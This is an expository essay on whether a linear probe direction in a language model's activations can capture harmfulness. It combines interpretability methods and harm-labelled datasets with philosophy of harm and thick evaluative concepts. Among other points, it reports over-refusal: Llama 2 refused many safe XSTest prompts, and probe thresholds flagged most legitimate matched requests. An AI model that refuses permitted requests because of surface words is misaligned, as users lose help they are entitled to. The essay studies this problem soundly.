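# Can a linear direction in activation space capture the concept of harmfulness?

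## Linear probes, directions and evaluative concepts

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a weighted sum of numbers inside a language model. Developers train probes to detect harmful requests, largely because probes add little computation when the model already produces those numbers. Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect cyberattack requests, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them.

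A linear probe for harmfulness treats it as a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. But calling a request harmful partly describes what it would cause and partly judges that to be bad, and some philosophers hold that the two parts of such a concept are inseparable. Whether one direction can capture harmfulness depends both on what models compute and on what kind of concept harmfulness is.

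The requests "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" share most of their words, but the first is about stopping a program that has hung. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses contrasts of this kind to test language models, with 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts, each a minimal edit of a safe one. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words. A linear probe for harmfulness can also respond to particular words instead of to whether a request is harmful, and nothing in its formula prevents this.

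### From text to a score

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, probed, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. On the account in Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its own output to it:

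new vector = old vector + output of the layer

This running total is the residual stream, and its value for a token at a given layer is the token's activation there. Because layers add to the total, an early layer's contribution can remain until a much later layer uses it. *Talking Heads* documents this kind of communication between layers in two language models. A contribution can also remain without any later layer using it, so a probe that detects information in the activation doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

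In the models behind chatbots, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The two example requests both begin "How do I kill a", so their activations are identical at every layer for those words and can differ only at later tokens. Probes therefore usually take the activation at the last token or pool the activations of all the tokens. When Abdelwahab and colleagues probed the last token's vector before any layer had processed it, accuracy was close to chance.

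A logistic probe, a common linear kind, computes

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation and w is a vector with one weight per coordinate. The dot product w·x multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function σ converts it to a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Training adjusts w and b to push p towards 1 on examples labelled "harmful" and towards 0 on the rest, while the model stays fixed. This takes very little computing. As a demonstration, *Undercurrent* (2026) trained a logistic probe on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to pick out toxic comments from a sample of 2,000. Each run took about four minutes on a laptop.

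A direction can also come straight from averages. Take the mean activation of the harmful examples, μ_harm, subtract the mean activation of the harmless ones, μ_safe, and divide by the length of the result:

v = (μ_harm − μ_safe) / ‖μ_harm − μ_safe‖, with score s(x) = v·x

This v is the difference-of-means direction, and s(x) is the activation's projection onto it. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) computed this direction for each of five models from just 100 harmful and 100 ordinary requests.

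Suppose, unrealistically, that activations had two coordinates. The harmful training requests average (5, 6) and the harmless ones (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). If the Python request has the activation (3, 2), its score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. If the request about killing a person has the activation (4, 6), its score is 7.2. The harmful and harmless means score 7.8 and 2.8, so a threshold halfway between them, at 5.3, separates the two requests. A logistic probe with w = v and b = −5.3 draws the same boundary. It gives the Python request a probability of about 0.13 of being harmful, and the request about killing a person about 0.87.

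An activation of (8, 3) also scores 7.2, even though it is as far from (4, 6) as the two class means are from each other. The score discards every difference at right angles to v. Two requests that are harmful for unrelated reasons can therefore get the same score, which is what a detector needs. But if a harmful request differs from a harmless one only at right angles to v, no threshold on this score can separate them.

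### Measuring a probe and intervening on a model

Researchers usually grade probes by AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. If two harmful requests score 7.2 and 4.0 and two harmless ones score 3.4 and 5.0, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. The GPT-2 toxicity probe had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on the layer. Because AUC measures only order, a probe can keep a good AUC on a new dataset where every score is higher, even though its old threshold now flags nearly everything.

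Scoring an activation doesn't change the model's behaviour, so researchers intervene to find out what a direction does. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it runs, replacing x with x + αv, and researchers check whether the output changes. In the toy example, α = 3.8 raises the Python request's score from 3.4 to 7.2; in a real model, researchers would check whether the model then treated the request as dangerous. Ablation removes a component of the activation. For a single direction, it replaces x with x − (v·x)v, whose projection onto v is zero, and anything the model can no longer do depended on that direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an early use of this idea, amnesic probing, in which researchers removed the information a probe had found and measured the model's behaviour without it. The probe's performance was a poor guide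 to how much the task depended on that information.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for looking along single directions is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions (Park, Choe and Veitch, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*). In a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the interpretability researcher Smith distinguishes a weak form, in which many concepts are directions that a linear probe can read, from a strong form, in which every concept the model represents is a direction. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative.

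Some known features need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which they use for calendar arithmetic. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) have since shown in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

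These cases count against the strong form, but a harm detector doesn't depend on it. The detector needs harmfulness to be among the concepts that a direction can represent. The weak form doesn't guarantee this, because finding directions for many other concepts, such as sentiment or gender, doesn't show that harmfulness has one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis is testable only for a particular model, place in the model, feature and dataset. One of their examples is a model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when the pieces on the board were labelled as black or white, but 99% when the same pieces were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A poor result for "harmful" might likewise mean that the model sorts requests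 by a related distinction, such as whether they involve dangerous topics or illegal acts, that doesn't match the labels.

A linear probe may fail to recover a feature even if the model stores it along a direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng) treats storage and linear recovery as separate claims, because a model holds many features in the same coordinates and the probe has to separate one from the others.

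### Thin and thick concepts

Philosophers distinguish thin from thick evaluative concepts. Thin concepts, such as good, wrong and permissible, evaluate while describing very little. If someone says that Max is good, we learn that the speaker approves of Max but hardly anything about what Max is like. Thick concepts both evaluate and describe. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, calling Jane courageous praises her and also says that she is willing to face risk. Generous, rude and cruel are thick concepts too, and so is murder, because calling a killing "murder" condemns it. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985 for concepts that guide action and whose correct use also depends on what the world is like.

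Valence is whether an evaluation is positive or negative. "Generous" has positive valence, and "rude" and "cruel" have negative valence. "Thrifty" and "stingy" differ in valence but can describe much the same habits with money. A direction that tracked valence alone would not distinguish "rude" from "cruel", even though they apply to very different conduct.

Some philosophers think thick and thin evaluative concepts differ only in degree. On that view, "harmful" falls somewhere between "wrong" and "murder". It is negative and has some descriptive content, because it implies injury, damage or loss, but it is broad enough to cover poisoning, fraud and slander.

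Abdelwahab and colleagues trained a linear probe on one such thick concept, envy, which names a feeling about other people's advantages and usually implies criticism of whoever feels it. They used 15,350 short texts in pairs. The two texts in each pair imitated the structure of the same template, but only one involved envy. Accuracy was well above chance at every layer after the initial embedding. However, accuracy on such a dataset is only one of the things people mean when they say that a direction captures a concept.

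### Three senses of "capture"

A direction captures harmfulness in the least demanding sense, *separation*, if it scores harmful requests above harmless ones in a labelled set. Schwarz's five directions did this almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a test of 320 unseen harmful requests and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest. Safe prompts like the one about the Python process therefore rarely scored above harmful requests.

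A probe can still separate classes by relying on a surface cue, a word or phrasing that accompanies the label in a dataset but isn't what the label means. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from grammar, where a probe for grammatical categories can succeed by detecting which word is present, because a given word usually belongs to the same category. Similarly, a harm probe could succeed by detecting topics such as malware, weapons and poisons.

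*Generalisation* is a stricter requirement, because the direction must still separate harmful from harmless on new kinds of harm and when surface cues are controlled. Schwarz controlled for these cues with 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic and in a similar form, such as deploying a piece of malware and analysing it for an authorised investigation. AUC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, which is well above chance, so part of the distinction survived. But the old thresholds were close to useless, because they flagged between 69% and 99% of the legitimate requests as well as at least 94% of the harmful ones. Matched pairs alone do not test new kinds of harm, which would require learning a direction from, say, requests about violence and trying it on requests about fraud. Other changes in the data can also make a probe fail. Kramár and colleagues found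 that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

The third sense is *use*, meaning that the model relies on the direction when it judges harm. Even high probe accuracy cannot establish this, because activations may contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Gupta and colleagues found a small example. Late hours shift a weekday's activation slightly towards the next day on the circle, and early hours shift it towards the previous day, yet steering along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision models that count objects, swapping some activations changed the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

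A developer who wants a filter does not need to show that the model uses the direction, since a direction that plays no part in the model's computation may still flag the right requests. Researchers who want to explain how the model represents harm do need to show this, and they have to choose the test carefully. If a model stops refusing after they ablate a direction, they may have removed only its tendency to refuse, and it may still classify the request as harmful.

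## What counts as harm, and what the training labels record

Researchers train and test a harm probe on labelled requests, so the probe's scores are right or wrong only relative to those labels. The labels are judgements about requests, whereas most philosophical accounts of harm concern events that leave a particular person worse off. Philosophers also disagree about when an event does that.

### Worse off than otherwise

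On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off had it not happened. A broken leg harms a hiker because the hiker's month would have gone better without it. The account also covers painless killing, since the victim loses the good years that would have followed. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, contrast it with the causal account, on which harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state. The causal account has trouble with painless killing if a bad state must be bad in itself, because being dead is not usually thought to be bad in itself.

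The philosopher Ben Bradley raised two objections to the counterfactual account, and Hanna (2015) quotes and tries to answer them in *Harm*. The first concerns omissions. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, when Batman seems only to have failed to benefit him. The second concerns preemption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

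Hanna accepts more of this than many readers will. If the Joker harms Robin, he does so only by changing Batman's mind, so Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too, if only slightly. Hanna argues that the heart attack harms Batman in one respect, because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of his future, but that it doesn't harm him overall.

That reply works less well when the person who causes the injury would otherwise have caused a worse one. Suppose a man in a rage chokes someone, but would otherwise have dismembered him just as freely. The victim is better off than he would have been, so on the original account the choking benefits him. Hanna finds this unacceptable and revises the account for free acts, comparing what happened with a situation in which the attacker doesn't try to hurt the victim at all.

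Adam Wingårdh argues, as summarised in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that the victim would not have been. If so, the counterfactual account fails for ordinary harms such as broken legs, as well as for unusual cases such as the cannonball one.

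### Setbacks, wrongs and Bradley's proposal

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg treats harm as the invasion of an interest. Someone has an interest in a thing if they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Only people can invade interests in this legal sense, although Feinberg grants that an earthquake does enormous harm in the ordinary sense.

Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) distinguishes harms from wrongs, though the word "harm" is often used for both. As Henberg explains in *Taming the Beast*, a review of the book, a harm is a setback to someone's interests, and a wrong is a morally indefensible violation of someone's rights. Feinberg argued that the criminal law should prohibit only setbacks that are also wrongs. Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015) gives the example of a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars, either by accident or to a thief. Rabenberg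 holds that the harm is the same in both cases and that the theft adds only a wrong.

Feinberg also used a baseline to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. Giving a stranger a hundred dollars lifts them above the baseline, so withholding the money does not harm them. Rescuing a drowning stranger only restores them to the baseline, so on Feinberg's view failing to attempt an easy rescue is a harm.

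Bradley concluded from the failure of existing accounts that moral theory should do without the concept of harm, which he called a "Frankensteinian jumble". He also thought that moralising distorts judgements about harm, because people more readily call an act harmful if they think it wrong. Johansson and Risberg reply that failed analyses don't show that a concept is a jumble, and that if moralising distorts some intuitions, theorists have a reason to discount the intuitions that conflict with a simple account. They propose that to harm someone is to affect their well-being adversely, and they leave "affect adversely" unanalysed. They concede that this is less informative than rival accounts. For instance, it doesn't settle the golf clubs case, which they regard as a merit because they find the case unclear. An account that leaves such cases open would be less useful as instructions for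 annotators, who have to choose a label.

### Two formal definitions

In 2022 two groups wrote definitions of harm that a computer could in principle apply. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm done by an action a, taken in context x and followed by outcome y, against a default action ā:

harm(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

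The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action could have led to. P is the probability that the default action would have led to y\*, given what actually happened, and U is the utility of an outcome, or how good it is for the affected person. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default action, so possible benefits don't cancel possible harms.

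Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so survival rates alone cannot distinguish them. With "no treatment" as the default, and utilities of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the first treatment has an expected harm of 0. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it.

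Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a yes-or-no definition. An event harms someone if two conditions hold for some alternative to it:

- **H1.** The utility of the actual outcome is below a default utility d.
- **H2.** The event, as opposed to the alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The definition of "strict" harm adds a third condition, H3, that the alternative would not have led to something worse. A self-driving car that injures its passenger by swerving into a fence to avoid a much worse crash can therefore harm the passenger without strictly harming them.

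H2 relies on a theory of causation built to handle preemption, and the heart attack shows how it works. Let each variable be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't: H for the heart attack, C for the cannonball's impact, S for death from the heart attack, K for death from the cannonball and D for death from either. The causal model is

S = H
K = 1 if C = 1 and S = 0, otherwise 0
D = 1 if S = 1 or K = 1, otherwise 0

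The actual values are H = 1 and C = 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. If we remove the heart attack by setting H to 0, S becomes 0, but K becomes 1 and Batman still dies, so the simple counterfactual test finds no harm. Beckers and colleagues also allow a test in which H changes while other chosen variables keep their actual values. The cannonball did not kill Batman, so K stays at 0. With H = 0 and K = 0, D is 0 and Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If life has utility 1, death has utility 0 and the default utility is 1, conditions H1 and H2 both hold and the heart attack harmed him.

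The formula from Richens and colleagues gives zero harm in cases like this, so they also offer a version that follows only some causal paths. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. This version ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve's behaviour, so it compares the theft with a case where neither of them steals the clubs and Bob keeps them. The theft therefore counts as harm.

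Both definitions need a causal model, a utility function and a default. The default is an action for Richens and colleagues and a level of utility for Beckers and colleagues. The difference matters when a doctor correctly prescribes a drug and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If prescribing the drug is the default action, there is no harm under the first definition, because the doctor took that action. Under the second definition, the drug can still count as having harmed the patient.

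Neither group has a general method for choosing the default from the facts of a case. Beckers and colleagues consider a diner who leaves no tip. They conclude that the diner harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default includes one, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. Richens and colleagues treat the golf clubs similarly. Alice does no harm by keeping clubs that she merely thought of giving to Bob, but she does if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for them. In both examples, the default depends on a judgment about what people owe each other or can reasonably expect, and that judgment must be made before harm can be calculated.

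Under the first definition, the expected harm of a chatbot answering a request, rather than refusing it, depends on what the user would do after a refusal. If the user would find the same instructions in a minute with a search engine, answering adds almost no harm, even when the instructions are for something terrible. The wording of a prompt doesn't show what the user would do after a refusal or what they intend, so a label based on the prompt alone can at best record a guess about the typical person who would send it.

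### Is "harmful" thick, thin or descriptive?

Bradley held that an account of harm shouldn't presuppose that harming is wrong, and Rabenberg agrees. A boulder that falls on a walker does the same harm whether or not somebody pushed it, and self-defence harms the attacker even when it is justified. On this view, "harmful" is a descriptive term about welfare, and it usually carries disapproval only because people usually object to lowered welfare. But someone who says that a new spray is harmful to mosquitoes may well be recommending it.

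Some philosophers explain thick terms in general this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* describes pragmatic views on which speakers who call someone "chaste" convey an evaluation that is not part of the word's meaning. At least some people accept that one can call a person chaste truthfully and neutrally, "whether or not this is a good thing".

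A defender of the thick reading can point to the defaults. Whether the diner harmed the waiter depends on what waiters are entitled to expect, and whether Alice harmed Bob depends on whether she owed him the clubs. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz went further and held that saying someone caused harm implies, by the meaning of the words, that they did something prima facie wrong. Bradley complained of moralising, but on this reading people who call an act harmful more readily when they think it wrong may be using the word correctly.

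"Harmful" is arguably thin too. The acts it covers have little in common except that they are bad for somebody, and Johansson and Risberg propose that being harmful is just being bad for somebody. But "harmful" still describes more than "wrong" does, because an act can be wrong without affecting anyone's welfare.

The descriptive reading seems right that harm need not involve a moral judgement of an act. It is less convincing that harm involves no evaluation at all, because someone has to decide what makes a life go well. Feinberg discusses a person who is cold-hearted and greedy but prosperous and contented. If interests depend on what people want, corrupting someone harms them only if they had a stake in being good, but if an excellent character is part of a person's good whatever they want, the corruption harms them regardless. A survey of life satisfaction would not settle which theory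 is correct. "Harmful" is therefore at least mildly thick when it describes what happens to a person, and "harmful request" usually adds a judgement about what the user wants help with.

### What the datasets label

XSTest, the set of safe and unsafe prompts with shared vocabulary, has ten types of safe prompt and eight types of unsafe contrast, with 25 prompts in each. The safe types include homonyms such as killing a Python process, figurative language, definitions, historical events and the privacy of fictional characters. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that the labels "safe" and "unsafe" mark what a well-calibrated model should refuse. They don't record whether anyone would come to harm. In effect, XSTest follows Bradley's advice and replaces the question of harm with the question of whether a model should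 refuse. This is easier to answer for a single prompt, but the answer can depend on anything that bears on refusal, including privacy and the law.

OR-Bench, from Cui and colleagues, tests whether models refuse too much. Tsatsos used two parts of it, 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but were labeled safe and 655 that were labeled toxic. Language models wrote and labeled the prompts, so a probe could match the labels by reproducing those models' mistakes. Because every prompt in OR-Bench touches on a sensitive topic, Tsatsos added 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy, to measure how often probes flag requests unrelated to safety.

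BeaverTails, which Ji and colleagues released in 2023, labels question-answer pairs. Human annotators check each pair against 14 categories of harm, such as animal abuse, privacy violation and financial crime, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. A question about building a bomb, paired with a refusal, can therefore be labeled safe. If a researcher trains a probe on activations from the question alone but uses the labels for the pair, some dangerous questions will be labeled safe.

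HarmBench, published by Mazeika and colleagues in 2024, lists behaviours that a model should not carry out and groups them into categories such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and copyright violation. It tests attacks that try to make models comply, so it has no matching set of harmless requests. Anyone who trains a probe on it has to take the harmless class from elsewhere, and the two classes may then differ in style as well as harm.

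A single binary label also hides disagreement. Two annotators may agree on every fact about the unpaid tip and still label it differently because they assume different defaults. A dataset that keeps one label per item records only one of their judgments.

Harm to a person, a harmful request and a violation of a provider's policy are different things, and one can occur without another even when everyone agrees on the facts. A user might ask for a peanut biscuit recipe and serve the biscuits to a guest with an allergy nobody knew about. The guest is seriously harmed, but the request was not harmful. A request for the full lyrics of a recent song may violate a copyright policy, and would fit one of HarmBench's categories, yet few people would call it harmful in the way that a request for an untraceable poison is. An employer might ask for help writing an honest but unfavourable reference, which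 costs a former employee a job. On Feinberg's account the reference harms the employee because it sets back their interests, though it needn't wrong them or violate any policy. By XSTest's standard, a model should presumably answer both the recipe request and the reference request, so a probe that gave both low scores would be correct, although each request leaves somebody worse off.

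## The argument that evaluation cannot be separated from description

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell argued that nobody can disentangle evaluation from description. If calling something harmful evaluates it, his argument covers "harmful". Philosophers call this the disentangling argument and mostly discuss it in connection with thick concepts. But *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) points out that McDowell never distinguished thick concepts from thin ones, and his remarks concern evaluative concepts in general. It therefore makes little difference to the argument whether "harmful" is closer to a thin concept like "wrong" or a thick one like "murder".

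### McDowell's outsider

McDowell was arguing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, whom he took to believe that the world contains no values to detect. On this view, a person who calls an act cruel must be noticing some neutral feature of the act and, separately, taking a negative attitude to it. Hare, like Charles Stevenson before him, included both the feature and the attitude in the meaning of thick words such as "cruel". In the version in *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, a thick word means roughly "this has the neutral qualities A, B and C, and I approve (or disapprove) of it because of them".

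McDowell asks us to imagine a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who doesn't understand what the community sees in it. Pekka Väyrynen sets out the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. If a concept splits into an attitude and a neutral description that covers exactly the same things as the concept, then an outsider could learn what the concept covers from the description alone, without understanding its evaluative point.
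2. An outsider who doesn't understand the evaluative point could not predict how insiders will apply the concept to new cases.
3. So the concept doesn't split in this way.

Most opponents of the argument grant premise 2 and deny that a concept's descriptive part has to cover exactly the same things as the concept. Chastity shows why premise 2 is plausible. Suppose the outsider knows that the community calls a widow chaste because she never took another lover, and a couple chaste because they waited for their wedding night. The outsider then has to decide whether a husband and wife who sleep apart because they can't stand each other are also chaste. All of these people have gone without sex, but an outsider with no idea why the community admires restraint has little to go on.

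McDowell spent much of the paper on the worry that, if the cases have nothing neutral in common, insiders aren't following a rule and are applying the word as they please. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* describes him as using Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Wittgenstein argued that even continuing the series 2, 4, 6 depends on training and on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If that is true of arithmetic, insiders who agree about new cases of chastity may be following a rule even though nobody can state it in neutral terms.

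Bernard Williams gave his own version in 1985, and traced the idea to a 1950s seminar where he heard it from Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot. He thought that people might be unable to pick up an evaluative concept unless they shared the evaluative interest behind it, at least in imagination. An anthropologist must "grasp imaginatively" the point of "chaste" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but needn't come to value chastity. Williams also thought that a sympathetic visitor could learn to speak a community's language and still be unable to translate its thick words, because the visitor's own language lacks the concepts. So disagreeing with the insiders isn't enough to make someone an outsider in the sense of premise 2, since an atheist historian can be an expert on what medieval Christians counted as blasphemy.

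### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of the argument often confuse three claims. The *outsider claim*, which is premise 2, is that nobody can learn what an evaluative concept covers without grasping its evaluative point, at least in imagination. *Shapelessness* is the claim that the things the concept covers share no pattern that can be stated in non-evaluative terms. *Inseparability* is the claim that the concept itself has no evaluative part that analysis could separate from a descriptive part.

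The meaning of "water" doesn't include being H2O, but chemists discovered that "water" and "H2O" cover the same stuff. Shapelessness rules out a similar discovery that an evaluative concept and a non-evaluative description cover the same things. A concept can cover varied things without being shapeless. Animals vary greatly when described in terms of physics, but as Roberts notes, they still have something non-evaluative in common, which is being animals. If cruelty is shapeless, then teasing a shy child, starving a dog and sending a mocking letter to a widow have in common only that they are cruel, or something else equally evaluative. This is compatible with supervenience, the principle that two things can't differ in value without differing in some other way, because supervenience doesn't require the things an evaluative concept covers to resemble each other.

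If evaluative concepts are shapeless, the outsider claim would be true because someone who attends only to neutral features is looking for a pattern that isn't there. The reverse inference, from the outsider claim to shapelessness, is much weaker. A code can follow a simple rule even if everyone who tries to break it fails, and an outsider might likewise fail to find a neutral pattern that exists. Roberts says that McDowell gives no argument that evaluative concepts are shapeless. McDowell shows that supervenience is compatible with shapelessness, which would explain the outsider's difficulty. Roberts adds that nobody has a decisive argument against shapelessness.

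Neither claim shows that evaluation and description are inseparable. That conclusion requires the further assumption that, if a concept is split into an evaluative part and a descriptive part, the descriptive part must cover exactly the same things as the whole concept. Brent Kyle, in his entry for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that this assumption is mistaken because the evaluative part can help determine what the concept covers. On his account, the disentangling argument threatens every view that gives a thick concept a neutral equivalent, whether or not it splits the concept into parts, and no others.

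Kyle and Roberts disagree about whether inseparability implies shapelessness. Kyle thinks a concept could be unanalysable and still cover the same things as some neutral concept, though he grants that few defenders of inseparability would want to say so. Roberts thinks these defenders are committed to shapelessness, because without it their position is hard to distinguish from its rivals. Kyle seems right that inseparability doesn't imply shapelessness, but someone who accepted a neutral equivalent would have to explain why the thick concept isn't just a concept of that neutral property with an attitude attached.

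### Hare's reply

Hare kept the two-component view and rejected the outsider claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a speaker can remove the evaluation from a thick word with scare quotes or a certain tone of voice. This leaves a neutral concept, which Kyle calls "des-chaste", that covers the same people as "chaste". Hare thought an outsider could learn to predict the community's verdicts by noticing how new cases resemble old ones.

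The obvious objection is that a speaker who puts "chaste" in scare quotes already understands "chaste", and so isn't an outsider. Kyle replies for Hare that this shows only that one way to reach the neutral concept is through the evaluative one, and there might be another. McDowell's supporters would answer that the resemblances between old and new cases are themselves evaluative, which Hare denied. Each side is then relying on its own answer to the question of shapelessness.

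Some words seem to fit Hare's view better than others. Foot, though she was arguing against him on a different matter, proposed in 1958 that anything that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect is rude. If everything rude also causes offence in this way, "rude" has an equivalent that an outsider could apparently learn. Whether that equivalent is neutral depends on what "respect" means. If respecting people means giving them the consideration they deserve, the equivalent is still evaluative. If it means following whatever manners they expect, the equivalent is neutral but may no longer match "rude". For example, a host might take offence when a black guest sits at the same table as white guests, but few people today would call the guest rude.

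Hare also held that a person who judges an act good because it has some neutral quality must, to be consistent, judge anything else with that quality good too. Many philosophers find this consequence of his view hard to accept. Roberts concludes that if the outsider claim is true, the argument defeats analyses like Hare's, in which the neutral part of a word's meaning determines what the word applies to. Later defenders of separability have mostly conceded this and looked for other kinds of analysis.

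### Giving the evaluation some of the work

Simon Blackburn thinks that an attitude can be separate from a description and still affect what a word applies to. He imagines people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer. They might not use the sneering word for the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti, who was fat but "so transcendentally uncontemptible in other ways". An outsider who noticed that everyone they sneered at was fat would wrongly expect them to sneer at Pavarotti too. Roberts points out that the example works only if nobody can list the exceptions in advance. If the sneerers exempted all great singers and nobody else, "fat and not a great singer" would be a neutral description that covers the same people, and McDowell's argument would apply again.

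Blackburn also thinks that moral criticism depends on separability. He takes people who call grown women "cute" to be responding with admiration or envy to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. He argues that to object to this, we have to be able to describe the appearance and then ask whether it deserves the response. Väyrynen replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that defenders of inseparability can say nearly the same. They can agree that "cute" always has something to do with such an appearance, as long as the appearance isn't all of the word's descriptive content, and then deny that the appearance merits admiration in an adult.

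In Stephan Burton's analysis, calling an act selfish means saying that it is bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first, so the details of each case matter. Taking a benefit that could have gone to two other people might not be selfish, while taking one that could have gone to seven might be. "Putting oneself first" describes both acts, so it doesn't apply to exactly the same acts as "selfish". But Burton needs to say which details make an act selfish. If we can pick them out only by already understanding selfishness, his analysis doesn't explain the concept in simpler terms.

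Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka offered a more explicit analysis in 2009. On their account, calling a distribution just amounts to saying that

- it is good;
- it has certain features, which the definition leaves unnamed, to do with how things are shared out; and
- those features make any distribution that has them good.

Suppose three people bake twelve loaves, and one does half the work while the others do a quarter each. They could take four loaves each, or they could divide them six, three and three. One community thinks equal shares make a distribution good, so it calls the equal division just. Another thinks shares should match work, so it calls the unequal division just. Both communities mean the same thing by "just". An outsider who knows only the neutral part of the meaning, that justice concerns how things are shared out, can tell that the taste of the bread is irrelevant. To know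 which division a community will approve, the outsider also has to know which features that community thinks good.

Elstein and Hurka can therefore accept all three steps of the argument as stated above and still hold that "just" has separable parts. But their analysis doesn't support shapelessness. In the first community, the just distributions share a neutral feature, equality of shares. An outsider could notice this and predict every verdict without learning that anyone valued equality. Real communities have more complicated standards, so Roberts says that on this kind of analysis it is very unlikely, but not impossible, that the outsider would succeed.

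They treat many virtues and vices differently, because these involve a second evaluation. On their analysis, a courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm or the risk of it for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. Someone who jumps into a flooded river to save a child meets this condition, but someone who takes the same physical risk to win a small bet does not. To tell the two apart, we have to judge what is worth risking one's life for before asking whether the act as a whole was good. Väyrynen calls the judgement about worthwhile goals an embedded evaluation and the judgement about the whole act a global one.

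Roberts, who wants to defend inseparability, shows that proving thick concepts are shapeless wouldn't be enough to refute all such analyses. Someone could define a tactful act as one that relates to people's feelings and is good because of features that follow no neutral pattern from one case to the next. That analysis is fully compatible with shapelessness, but it still splits "tactful" into "good" and a neutral description.

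### Is the evaluation part of the meaning?

Most of the analyses above place the evaluation in the meaning of a thick word. Väyrynen thinks that speakers usually convey it pragmatically, by communicating more than their words mean. Someone who says "There is the door" may be telling a visitor to leave, although the sentence only locates a door. On this view, calling someone "chaste" conveys approval of sexual restraint in a similar way.

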